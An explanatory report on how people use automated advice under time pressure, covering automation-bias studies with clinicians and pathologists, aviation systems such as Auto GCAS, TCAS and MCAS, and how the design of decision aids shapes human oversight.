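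The Kenyan officers also left good advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed 19.5 per cent and partly followed 57.3 per cent, and the experts thought the officers' response unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases.

Even good advice that people follow may change little. Copenhagen's dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the cardiac arrests that the software detected, and a sepsis alert that brings antibiotics forward by four minutes is unlikely to save many lives. A correcting aid can help most where experts often miss something, as they do with high-risk heart patients, and where treatment works better if it starts sooner.

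## How people use AI advice when time is short

A doctor can switch to a model's answer more or less often, rightly or wrongly, depending on how much time she has and whether she sees the advice before or after making up her mind.

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have done better alone. Psychologists use the related term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust automated advice instead of checking it. This bias can also make people miss problems that the machine didn't flag.

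### Two anchors

If the doctor sees the advice first, the machine's answer becomes an anchor that pulls her judgement towards it. If she decides first, the anchor is her own answer. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe both effects with one formula, a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

final odds = (odds at first)^γ × (strength of the evidence)^α × (strength of the advice)^β

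Someone who weighs everything correctly has exponents of 1. Anchoring on the advice means a β above 1, and anchoring on one's first view means a γ above 1. Suppose the trauma doctor thinks the odds are 2 to 1 against heavy bleeding, and the advice should multiply the odds of bleeding by four. With no other evidence, she should end up at 2 to 1 in favour of bleeding. If β is 2 and γ is 1, she ends up at 8 to 1 in favour. If β is 1 and γ is 3, she ends up at 2 to 1 against and keeps her first answer.

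Rastogi and colleagues tested the first kind of anchor on 47 people recruited online, who predicted whether students would pass a class. After some practice, participants judged 36 students with the AI's prediction already on the screen. In eight cases, the researchers had replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. People rejected these wrong predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. With so few people, the true difference could be anything from under 2 percentage points to 27. Some of the agreement with the AI was reasonable, because the researchers had told participants it was 85 per cent accurate when only 58 per cent of the predictions they saw were right.

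In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered before they saw the AI's advice. They generally kept their first answer, but followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision. In the other experiment, extra time reduced reliance on the AI. Both results make sense if time helps people move away from whichever answer they started with.

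The evidence-accumulation model, in which a person tallies cues until one answer is far enough ahead, explains why advice has more effect when time is short. If the advice comes first and counts as one cue, wrong advice does the same harm as a mistaken first impression, and that harm is greater when the junior doctor is hurried. Correct advice also helps him more when he is hurried, raising his accuracy from 69 to 88 per cent, compared with 84 to 90 per cent when he has more time.

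On average, the junior doctor gains if the advice is right more often than one of his own cues, each of which is right 60 per cent of the time. The senior doctor's cues are right 80 per cent of the time, so she needs better advice to gain. If both are in a hurry, advice that is right 70 per cent of the time would raise the junior doctor's accuracy from 69 to 74 per cent and lower the senior doctor's from 94 to 92 per cent.

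If she has already answered, her diagnosis is ahead by two cues. Contrary advice that counts as one cue cuts the lead to one, so she will keep her answer unless she gives the advice more weight or has time to look for more cues.

### Logic puzzles with a timer

Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders in experiments with lay people, who prescribed medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a correct but second-best one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent. The researchers defined over-reliance as choosing the same second-best or wrong medicine as the AI. A timer turned red after the suggested one minute per alien, but participants could take longer.

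In the first experiment, 159 people worked with and without the timer in alternating five-minute shifts. Over-reliance on advice shown first rose only from 51 to 56 per cent with the timer, a difference that could be due to chance. People kept up their pace after the timer disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked either with the timer throughout or without it. The scores in the table give half credit for a second-best medicine.

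| Order of advice | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Time per puzzle, no timer | Time per puzzle, timer | Score, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 86 s | 44 s | 51% |
| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 76 s | 41 s | 74% |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79 s | 55 s | 76% |

This time the timer clearly increased over-reliance on advice shown first. People who had to answer first copied fewer of the AI's mistakes, but their scores were about the same, so they probably also turned down some good advice. They took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. At these speeds, people would score about 65 points an hour with advice first, 50 when they answered first, and 42 with no advice.

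Showing the advice first is therefore better for someone with a long queue of small decisions. A trauma doctor with one patient benefits less from the extra speed, and copying a wrong answer could kill the patient.

### Trauma clinicians against the clock

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 35 clinicians trained in trauma care, most of them doctors, from six hospital systems. Each worked through 12 cases based on injured children treated at a hospital in Washington, chosen because it was hard to tell whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In each case, a recording of about 90 seconds reported what the ambulance crew and the examining doctor had found. The clinicians had to decide on both treatments no later than 30 seconds after it ended. One clinician had trouble with the videos, so the analysis covers 34 people and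 816 decisions.

In three of the cases, the clinicians had no help. In another three, a screen summarised the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the screen also gave a recommendation on each treatment when the voice stopped. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. They told the clinicians that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

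Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support (plausible range 1.21 to 2.70), and their accuracy rose from about 56% to about 65%. With the summary alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, but the plausible range of 0.79 to 1.98 includes both some harm and a large benefit. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that adding recommendations is better than giving the summary alone. Neither display made the clinicians slower.

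Many clinicians decided too early for the recommendations to help. They gave about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs at the hospital, but before getting the examination findings. The table shows the results for cases with recommendations.

| What the clinician did | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
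| Was already right and stayed right | 88 | 29 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15 | 1 |
| First answered afterwards and was right | 29 | 6 |
| Was already wrong and stayed wrong | 51 | 26 |
| Changed or first answered afterwards and was wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

Clinicians who already had a wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared changed it in 15 of 66 cases (23 per cent). Those who already had a right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared gave it up in only 2 of 31 cases (6 per cent). The numbers are small, but experts who have already decided seem hard to mislead and also hard to correct.

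The recommendations may have helped less than the odds ratio suggests. Clinicians corrected only 16 of 408 answers (4 per cent) after a recommendation appeared. Answers they settled on before it appeared were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for answers given at the same stage with the summary alone. The displays were the same up to that point, so the recommendations can't have caused that difference directly. Some wrong answers dropped out of the first group because clinicians corrected them later, but too few to explain the whole gap, and chance probably explains some of it.

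An earlier recommendation would reach more clinicians before they decide, but the software would have less information and make more mistakes. If it waits for the full examination, the team may already be preparing blood that the child doesn't need. Aids that read X-rays don't have this problem, because the software can finish before the doctor opens the image.

### When the advice is wrong

Other professionals have been much easier to mislead. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced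 ones.

Language models can mislead doctors too, even when there is no hurry. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the others, a difference of 18 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the drop in the cases with errors was probably larger.

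Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested wrong advice together with time pressure. In their study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

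A common DNA test needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 estimates, the experts switched from the correct side to the wrong one after wrong advice, and they corrected 29 mistakes after correct advice. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of these changes may be noise.

These harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in each condition, but the countdown increased the average size of the resulting errors from 19 points to 28. The experts' final estimates were roughly a weighted average of their own earlier figure and the AI's. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50. If an expert's first estimate was 20 per cent and the AI's was 40, the final estimate would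 be about 28 per cent without the countdown and 29 with it. Both estimates cross the line, which may be why the countdown increased the size of the errors but not their number.

An AI's mistake is especially hard for experts to catch if they have made the same one. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), another analysis of this experiment, found that experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own wrong one. The countdown seemed to weaken this effect, though it increased reliance on the AI overall. False agreement is a particular risk with an aid that copies experts' judgements, because it will tend to share their mistakes and make the experts more confident.

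### Changing the order and content of advice

When they had a timer, Swaroop's participants took 14 seconds longer if they were required to give a first answer. In the earlier invented example, each minute of delay lowered a patient's chance of survival by 0.8 points on average, so 14 seconds would lower it by about 0.2. Withholding blood from a patient who is bleeding heavily lowers it by 40 points. The pause would be worthwhile if it prevented about one missed bleed in every 200 such patients and caused no new mistakes.

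Requiring experts to answer before they see the AI's advice might cause some errors, because people who have committed to an answer also reject good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who answered first accepted fewer AI recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. A required first answer makes most sense when the expert is usually better than the machine, and least when the machine is much better. The trauma clinicians formed an early view anyway, so an aid may not need to ask for one. It could compare its prediction with the treatments the doctor has already ordered and alert her only if they conflict.

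Showing doctors evidence instead of a recommendation avoids giving them a wrong answer. In the trauma experiment, the summary took no extra time, and clinicians said it helped them keep track of what they had heard and check their logic. But a summary may not show a doctor that she has misread the evidence, and without recommendations she loses the benefit of the correct ones.

More selective evidence might work better. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes 25 doctors who thought aloud while treating difficult sepsis cases, using information such as unusual features of the case or what other doctors had done. Different kinds of information helped with different parts of their reasoning, such as resolving a contradiction or considering an alternative. The doctors valued information most when it added to what they already knew. These findings are useful for designers, but they don't show that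 the doctors would save more patients.

Adding an explanation may not keep a wrong recommendation from misleading people. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer, and then saw its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not correct this.

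A third possibility is to give advice only when the machine is likely to do better than the person. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting reoffending in which this improved overall accuracy. It also saves reading time, but it withholds some correct advice because the software can only estimate who is more likely to be right. People may come to trust advice more when they see it less often. Swaroop and colleagues found this among people without a timer, but not among people with one, who already relied heavily on the advice. Staff may also take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong.

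Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. People who were also shown the AI's confidence got better at rejecting its wrong low-confidence predictions, but overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. A company checking thousands of invoices could use this policy because time saved on one invoice can be spent on another, but a doctor can't give a bleeding patient extra minutes when the AI's confidence is low.

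The best order also seems to depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would over-rely on the AI in the second. On hard timed puzzles, the half of participants who over-relied most scored 55 per cent when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they answered first. The other half scored about the same with either order and were faster with advice first. Personality is a weaker guide than past behaviour. Swaroop and colleagues found only weak links between over-reliance and standard personality traits. However, *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 810 lay people judging claims about food, found that those who tended to leave decisions to others asked for the AI's answer more often and spent less time on its explanations.

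### Do these results apply to real emergencies?

The lay experiments are good evidence of how timing affects reliance, but not of how much experts will rely on advice. The puzzles about aliens required no prior knowledge, so participants had no intuition to weigh against the AI's advice. The pathologists did have relevant intuition, and the countdown still increased the weight they gave to the AI's estimate, though only modestly.

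The timing of the advice may also explain why wrong advice misled radiologists so much more than trauma clinicians. The radiologists could see a suggestion as they rated each image, while most of the trauma clinicians had already decided when theirs appeared. But this compares two separate experiments, which also differed in the task and in how much the participants had learned to trust the AI.

Most experiments also use far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions lowered very experienced radiologists' accuracy by about 37 points. If 30 per cent of suggestions are wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, accuracy falls by an average of 11 points over all images, before counting any gain from correct suggestions. If only 5 per cent are wrong, it falls by less than 2 points. But people may check less carefully when a system is nearly always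 right, so each mistake could do more harm.

Written cases leave out much of a clinician's work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, notes that most randomised studies of language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In this study, doctors received suggestions while they were still gathering information in simulated consultations, and it too found signs of over-reliance. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical workers, who worried that AI would disrupt the shared understanding that crew members with different jobs depend on. A recommendation that the whole team can see may also be harder to reject than one on a private screen. Several of the trauma clinicians feared that ignoring one could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble, and a trainee surgeon expected to be more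 afraid of contradicting the AI in real life.

Evidence from live care points to the opposite problem, with Copenhagen's dispatchers and Kenya's clinical officers both leaving good advice unused. Frequent false alarms, which experiments rarely reproduce, may have been part of the reason in Copenhagen. So a hospital can't assume that its staff will trust an aid too much or too little. It can find out by running simulations at the pace of real emergencies, with some deliberately wrong advice, and counting how often staff switch to the aid's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

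## Letting the machine act when no time is left for a person

An aid that displays advice needs somebody to read it and respond. If harm will occur before anyone can do so, better advice won't help, and the designer has to choose between accepting the harm and letting the machine act alone. Most of the evidence on how to choose comes from aviation.

### Counting the seconds

A person can prevent an accident only if there is time for four steps:

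time left > time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act

Time runs out when the remedy would no longer work, which may be well before the accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour when a stationary lorry comes into view 60 metres ahead. The car needs 48 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within the first 12 metres, or 0.4 seconds. If she takes 0.5 seconds to notice the lorry, 0.4 to realise that it isn't moving, 0.2 to decide to brake and 0.4 to press the pedal, she will hit it at almost 80 kilometres an hour. Software that brakes after 0.2 seconds would stop the car with six metres to spare.

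Pilots usually have more time than drivers to respond to a collision warning. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, gives 15 to 35 seconds as the time between an airliner's collision instruction and the other aircraft's closest approach. A driver may get only a few seconds' warning, and has usually had far less training than a pilot.

Letting people switch the machine on when they need it doesn't help much. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, quotes the engineer William Rouse, who pointed out that anyone with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. In one experiment, people who grew tired while handling several tasks at once became less likely to turn on the automation, even when they were supposed to.

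### Comparing expected losses

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, choose between a person and a machine by comparing the expected value of each one's decisions. The designer needs to know how often each would miss a real danger or act needlessly, how common the danger is, and what each outcome costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, we can write:

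expected loss = *p* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *m* is the share of real dangers missed, and *f* is the share of safe occasions that lead to needless action. *M* and *F* are the harm done by a miss and by a needless action. Suppose the danger is real on one occasion in 1,000, a miss does 1,000 units of harm, and a needless action does 10.

| Who decides | Dangers missed | Needless actions | Expected loss per 1,000 occasions |
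|---|---|---|---|
| Person with enough time | 5% | 0.1% | 60 |
| Person without enough time | 30% | 0.1% | 310 |
| Machine | 2% | 0.5% | 70 |

The machine should take over from the person when time is so short that the person would miss about 6 per cent of dangers. But if a needless action caused a loss of 100 units, the expected loss would rise to about 520 for the machine and 400 for the hurried person, so the person should keep control even when short of time.

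Inagaki used a model of this kind to study aborted take-offs. When an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilots should stop if the aircraft is below its "take-off decision speed" and continue otherwise. They have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. At 150 knots, the aircraft covers 77 metres of runway each second.

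The model allows for false alerts and for pilots who hesitate or misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below the decision speed, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is just below that speed and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the situation.

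A clearer display would help the pilots. The usual message, "engine failure", means "stop" before the decision speed and "go" after it, so they have to interpret it when they have almost no time. Inagaki suggested displaying "go" or "abort" instead. In later experiments, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

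Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such accidents account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). A warning can't help a pilot who has passed out, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself.

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes software that predicts an aircraft's path from its measured position and motion, and compares that path with a stored map of ground heights. If a crash is about to happen, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up. This manoeuvre is enough for a fighter because it climbs so well. Slower aircraft also need climbing turns to the left and right.

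The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn at about 8.3 times the force of gravity. The F-16 began to dive from just over 17,000 feet, and after 22 seconds its nose was almost 50 degrees down. The instructor radioed "recover" twice. At 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. The student regained consciousness and pulled up too, and the aircraft got no lower than about 4,370 feet.

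At that speed and angle, the aircraft was losing roughly 840 feet a second and needed about 4,400 feet to pull out. Over ground at sea level, a pilot would have had about five more seconds to begin the same recovery, and each 1,000 feet of ground elevation would have cut that by more than a second. An alert pilot could have begun the recovery in time, but this one was unconscious.

The system's designers follow three rules in strict order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks last even though it is the system's purpose. If the software can't verify which way the aircraft is tilted, it switches itself off, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground. If it can't confirm that a crash is imminent, it does nothing, because pilots would turn off a system that kept interrupting them, and a needless pull-up could disorient them.

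The second rule is the main reason the system acts so late. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) examined how to bring the technology to small civilian aircraft. They want the system to act just before a manual recovery would take excessive skill or put too much force on the aircraft. A fighter can pull up harder, so its system can start the recovery later.

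US Air Force test teams consider a dive routine if the pilot has more than eight seconds to react, and high risk if the pilot has less than 2.5 seconds. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a trusted automatic recovery system. According to *TSM Theory and Practice*, this measure builds on work by the F-16 system's test team and took its present form after an F-22 test pilot died in a failed dive recovery. For a disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues would accept activation with 4 to 10 seconds left, although they admit nobody has validated these risk levels statistically.

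The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This count is more believable than most counts of lives saved, which often include people who would have survived anyway, because the system acts only when a pilot has little time left to recover. Air Combat Command reports that in earlier tests the system pulled up 1,670 times without a failure, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560.

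False activations have been rare. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep recalled three needless pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying by his squadron. Early users also complained that the system cut in during strafing runs, when pilots deliberately dive towards the ground to fire at targets. Pilots can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

A system like this can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. LeClair and colleagues propose that it should avoid the ground more reliably than an average pilot would with the same time left. They also use a risk ratio:

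risk ratio = collisions with the system ÷ collisions without it

The ratio's numerator includes collisions that the system isn't designed to prevent, those it tries but fails to prevent, and those it causes. Suppose 100 aircraft would crash without the system. If it isn't designed to prevent 20 of those crashes, fails to prevent another five, and causes one new crash, the ratio is 26/100, or 0.26.

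Every crash counts equally in the ratio, but LeClair and colleagues set a much stricter limit on crashes the system causes. In cruising flight, they would allow one dangerous false activation per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one failure to clear the ground per 1,000. The civilian version they tested avoided the ground in re-creations of past accidents, but the test lasted only 61 flight hours and exposed critical software faults.

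### Instructions that pilots can refuse

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have it, the systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS can't move the controls. Pilots should respond within five seconds. They may disregard an instruction if they are sure it is wrong, because the system occasionally gives needless ones.

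On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller didn't know what TCAS had told either crew.

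Lack of time doesn't fully explain this accident, because TCAS gave its instructions more than half a minute before the collision. The Russian crew had received two opposite orders, and the rules in force did not make clear enough which took priority. International rules now give TCAS priority. When two aircraft have to coordinate, a crew that exercises its right to refuse also endangers the people in the other aircraft, which strengthens the case for automatic action.

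If TCAS were linked to the autopilot, the crew would not have to choose between two voices, as long as they left the link switched on. LeClair and colleagues cite 2014 European standards for such a link. Aerospace America describes tests where researchers flew two helicopters at each other and software took control at the appropriate time.

Sometimes a machine needs to take over only a small part of the response. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted immediately to a ground warning but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. It would rarely retract them when it shouldn't, because it is hard to imagine why a pilot would want speed brakes and maximum thrust together.

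### A safety system that caused crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if it seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS soon after take-off, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

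The pilots could cut the power to the motor that MCAS used, but first they had to work out what was wrong. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash, and the same false readings set off other warnings that distracted the crews. When the pilots raised the nose, MCAS could push it down again a few seconds later. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but a US congressional investigation later found that one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

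The time limit therefore applies to a person stopping a machine as well as to a person doing its job. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval, but its safety depended on a pilot noticing a fault, understanding it, choosing a response and carrying it out within seconds. Boeing's revised version compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose appears too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

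LeClair and colleagues conclude from these crashes that designers must minimise the accidents a safety system causes as well as show that it prevents accidents. They propose sending the system's commands through an independent autopilot that permits only normal rates of movement. A false command would then be less violent and leave the pilot more time to correct it.

Pilots also need to know exactly how to disengage a system, since pushing harder on the controls may not work. At Nagoya in 1994, an Airbus pilot accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He decided to land anyway but didn't cancel the command correctly. The harder he pushed the nose down, the more the autopilot acted to raise it, and the aircraft crashed.

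### Cars that hold authority throughout

Auto GCAS controls an aircraft for a few seconds, whereas a driverless taxi drives the whole journey. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, publishes comparisons in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The count includes any crashes the software causes, so the result resembles a risk ratio well below 1. This is good evidence for machine control on the kinds of road where these cars have driven, though it comes from the company itself.

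A machine that performs well on average can still do badly in rare situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

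Expert recognition is also weak in unfamiliar situations, but a software fault can affect a whole fleet rather than one driver's car. A safe default can also be hard to find. A car that can't interpret a city street can often slow down and stop safely, but stopping in fast traffic may cause a crash.

### Conditions for letting a machine act alone

A shortage of time is not enough to justify automatic override. These cases suggest five further conditions:

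- The danger is narrow and measurable. Auto GCAS only has to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground.
- The sensors are reliable, and the software can tell when they aren't. MCAS had no second reading to check against.
- There is a default action that is nearly always safe. A fighter can climb, but a car on a freeway can't always stop.
- False activations are rare, and mild enough for a person to correct.
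- The operator knows how to disengage the machine and has time to do it.

Driverless cars don't meet the first condition, since they must handle everything that happens on a road. Their crash record suggests that very extensive testing can make up for this, but only in conditions like those tested.

Aegis, the combat system aboard USS Vincennes, has no such record to rely on because real attacks are rare. It has a fully automatic mode because an attack may leave the crew too little time to respond. But the danger depends partly on a pilot's intent, which no sensor can measure. Firing is also not a safe default, because nobody can undo it. Automatic fire is easier to justify when the target is almost certainly a missile than when it is an aircraft that might be an airliner.

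The trauma doctor from the invented case has two minutes, which is enough time to decide about the transfusion herself. Software could still take a smaller step for her by sending for the first cooler of blood as soon as its estimate passed a threshold, and notifying her. She could cancel the request if she disagreed, and if she was too busy to respond, the blood would already be on its way. A false alarm would waste some staff time and briefly tie up blood that another patient might need, but it would not give this patient an unnecessary transfusion.

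## How the choice of aid changes human oversight

Human oversight means that somebody can notice when a system is going wrong and change what happens. A doctor oversees the software both when she can cancel its request for blood and when she reads its estimate and orders the blood herself. What the person overseeing an aid has to do, and whether there is time to do it, depends on the kind of aid.

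### Why agreement with a copy proves little

Suppose experts make mistakes in 10 per cent of cases. A checker that catches 80 per cent of those mistakes, whatever caused them, leaves 2 per cent of cases wrong. An emulating aid that learned from the same experts might repeat 70 per cent of their mistakes. It can't reveal the ones it repeats, so at least 7 per cent of cases stay wrong:

remaining errors ≥ expert's error rate × share of those errors that the aid repeats

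The total will be higher if the expert ignores the aid when its answer differs from hers, or if she gives up a correct answer because of it.

The copy will nevertheless look better in daily use. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question such as whether a patient is bleeding heavily, the independent checker contradicts the doctor in 20 per cent of the cases she gets right, and the copy in only 5 per cent.

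| Per 1,000 cases | Independent checker | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the doctor | 740 | 925 |
| Agrees, and both are wrong | 20 | 70 |
| Disagrees with the doctor | 260 | 75 |
| Disagrees, and the doctor is wrong | 80 | 30 |

When a doctor agrees with the checker, the chance that the doctor is right rises from 90 to 97 per cent, compared with only 92 per cent when the doctor agrees with the copy. But a hospital that scored the two aids by how often its doctors agreed with them would choose the copy.

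A checker can also share an expert's mistakes without having learned from her if both rely on the same faulty information. For example, a second doctor who sees the same incorrect blood pressure reading will probably agree with the first.

The doctor needs time to get the full benefit of the independent checker. Its answer differs from hers in 260 cases, and she was right in 180 of them. If she has time to settle only half of the disagreements correctly and keeps her own answer in the rest, 6 per cent of cases end up wrong instead of 2 per cent.

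### What to measure

| Design | What the overseer does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Emulating aid | Looks for mistakes in answers that seem right | Outcomes where aid and expert agreed, and the share of known expert errors that the aid repeats |
| Correcting aid | Settles disagreements before the decision loses its value | Who was right in each kind of disagreement, and how much time was left for review |
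| Automatic override | Tests the system, limits where it can act and reviews what it did | Missed dangers, false activations and the harm they caused |

Checking an emulating aid against outcomes need not take long. In the example, an audit of 200 cases in which the doctor and the aid agreed would find about 15 mistakes with the copy and five with the checker. Outcomes can't show whether an aid has copied the right values, such as the priorities in DARPA's In the Moment programme. To judge those values, an overseer has to read the aid's settings and decide whether the medical service could defend them in public.

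For a correcting aid, the hospital needs to record the doctor's answer, the aid's answer, the time of the alert, the last moment at which treatment would have worked, and what was wrong with the patient. If an alert appeared five seconds before that moment, the doctor could not have usefully reviewed it, even if they clicked on it. Some outcomes will be missing, as they were for the untested heart patients.

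People oversee an automatic override mostly before and after it acts. Tests alone can seldom show that false activations are rare enough. If a system runs for *n* hours without a false activation, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. LeClair and colleagues propose a limit of one dangerous false activation per 100,000 flight hours. Confirming that a system meets this limit would take about 300,000 hours without one, far more than their civilian prototype flew. The operator therefore has to restrict the system's use at first, investigate every activation, and be ready to switch it off across the fleet.

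### Losing the skill to oversee

An aid that gives its answer before the expert decides reduces the practice and feedback that intuition depends on. A doctor who accepts a recommendation straight away makes no judgement of her own to check against the patient's outcome. After several hundred patients, she may have had little practice at deciding for herself. An aid that shows nothing until she has decided preserves that practice. If it later shows her how the case turned out, it also adds feedback that emergency staff often lack.

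The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight possible growths. It compares examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after the centres adopted it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

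Critics soon pointed out that the study did not randomise doctors or periods, and that the centres had become much busier. The later period had 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, and rushed or tired doctors would also find fewer growths. Even with the software, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. A heavier workload or different patients could explain that, and so could a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for. Three months also seems very quick for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 examinations to lose that much skill. A better study would follow doctors for years and switch the software off on randomly chosen days.

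Even a modest loss of skill would matter where people are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. If an aid is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and doctors catch 60 per cent of its errors, 2 per cent of cases end up wrong. If lack of practice halves the share they catch, that figure rises to 3.5 per cent, although the software hasn't changed. A hospital can check for lost skill by giving staff regular simulated cases without the aid. Pilots probably lose little skill by using Auto GCAS, because they still do nearly all the flying.

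### US rules on medical software

In the United States, the rules for a decision aid depend on whether it legally counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, clinical software doesn't count as one if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. In guidance from January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for such a review. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law.

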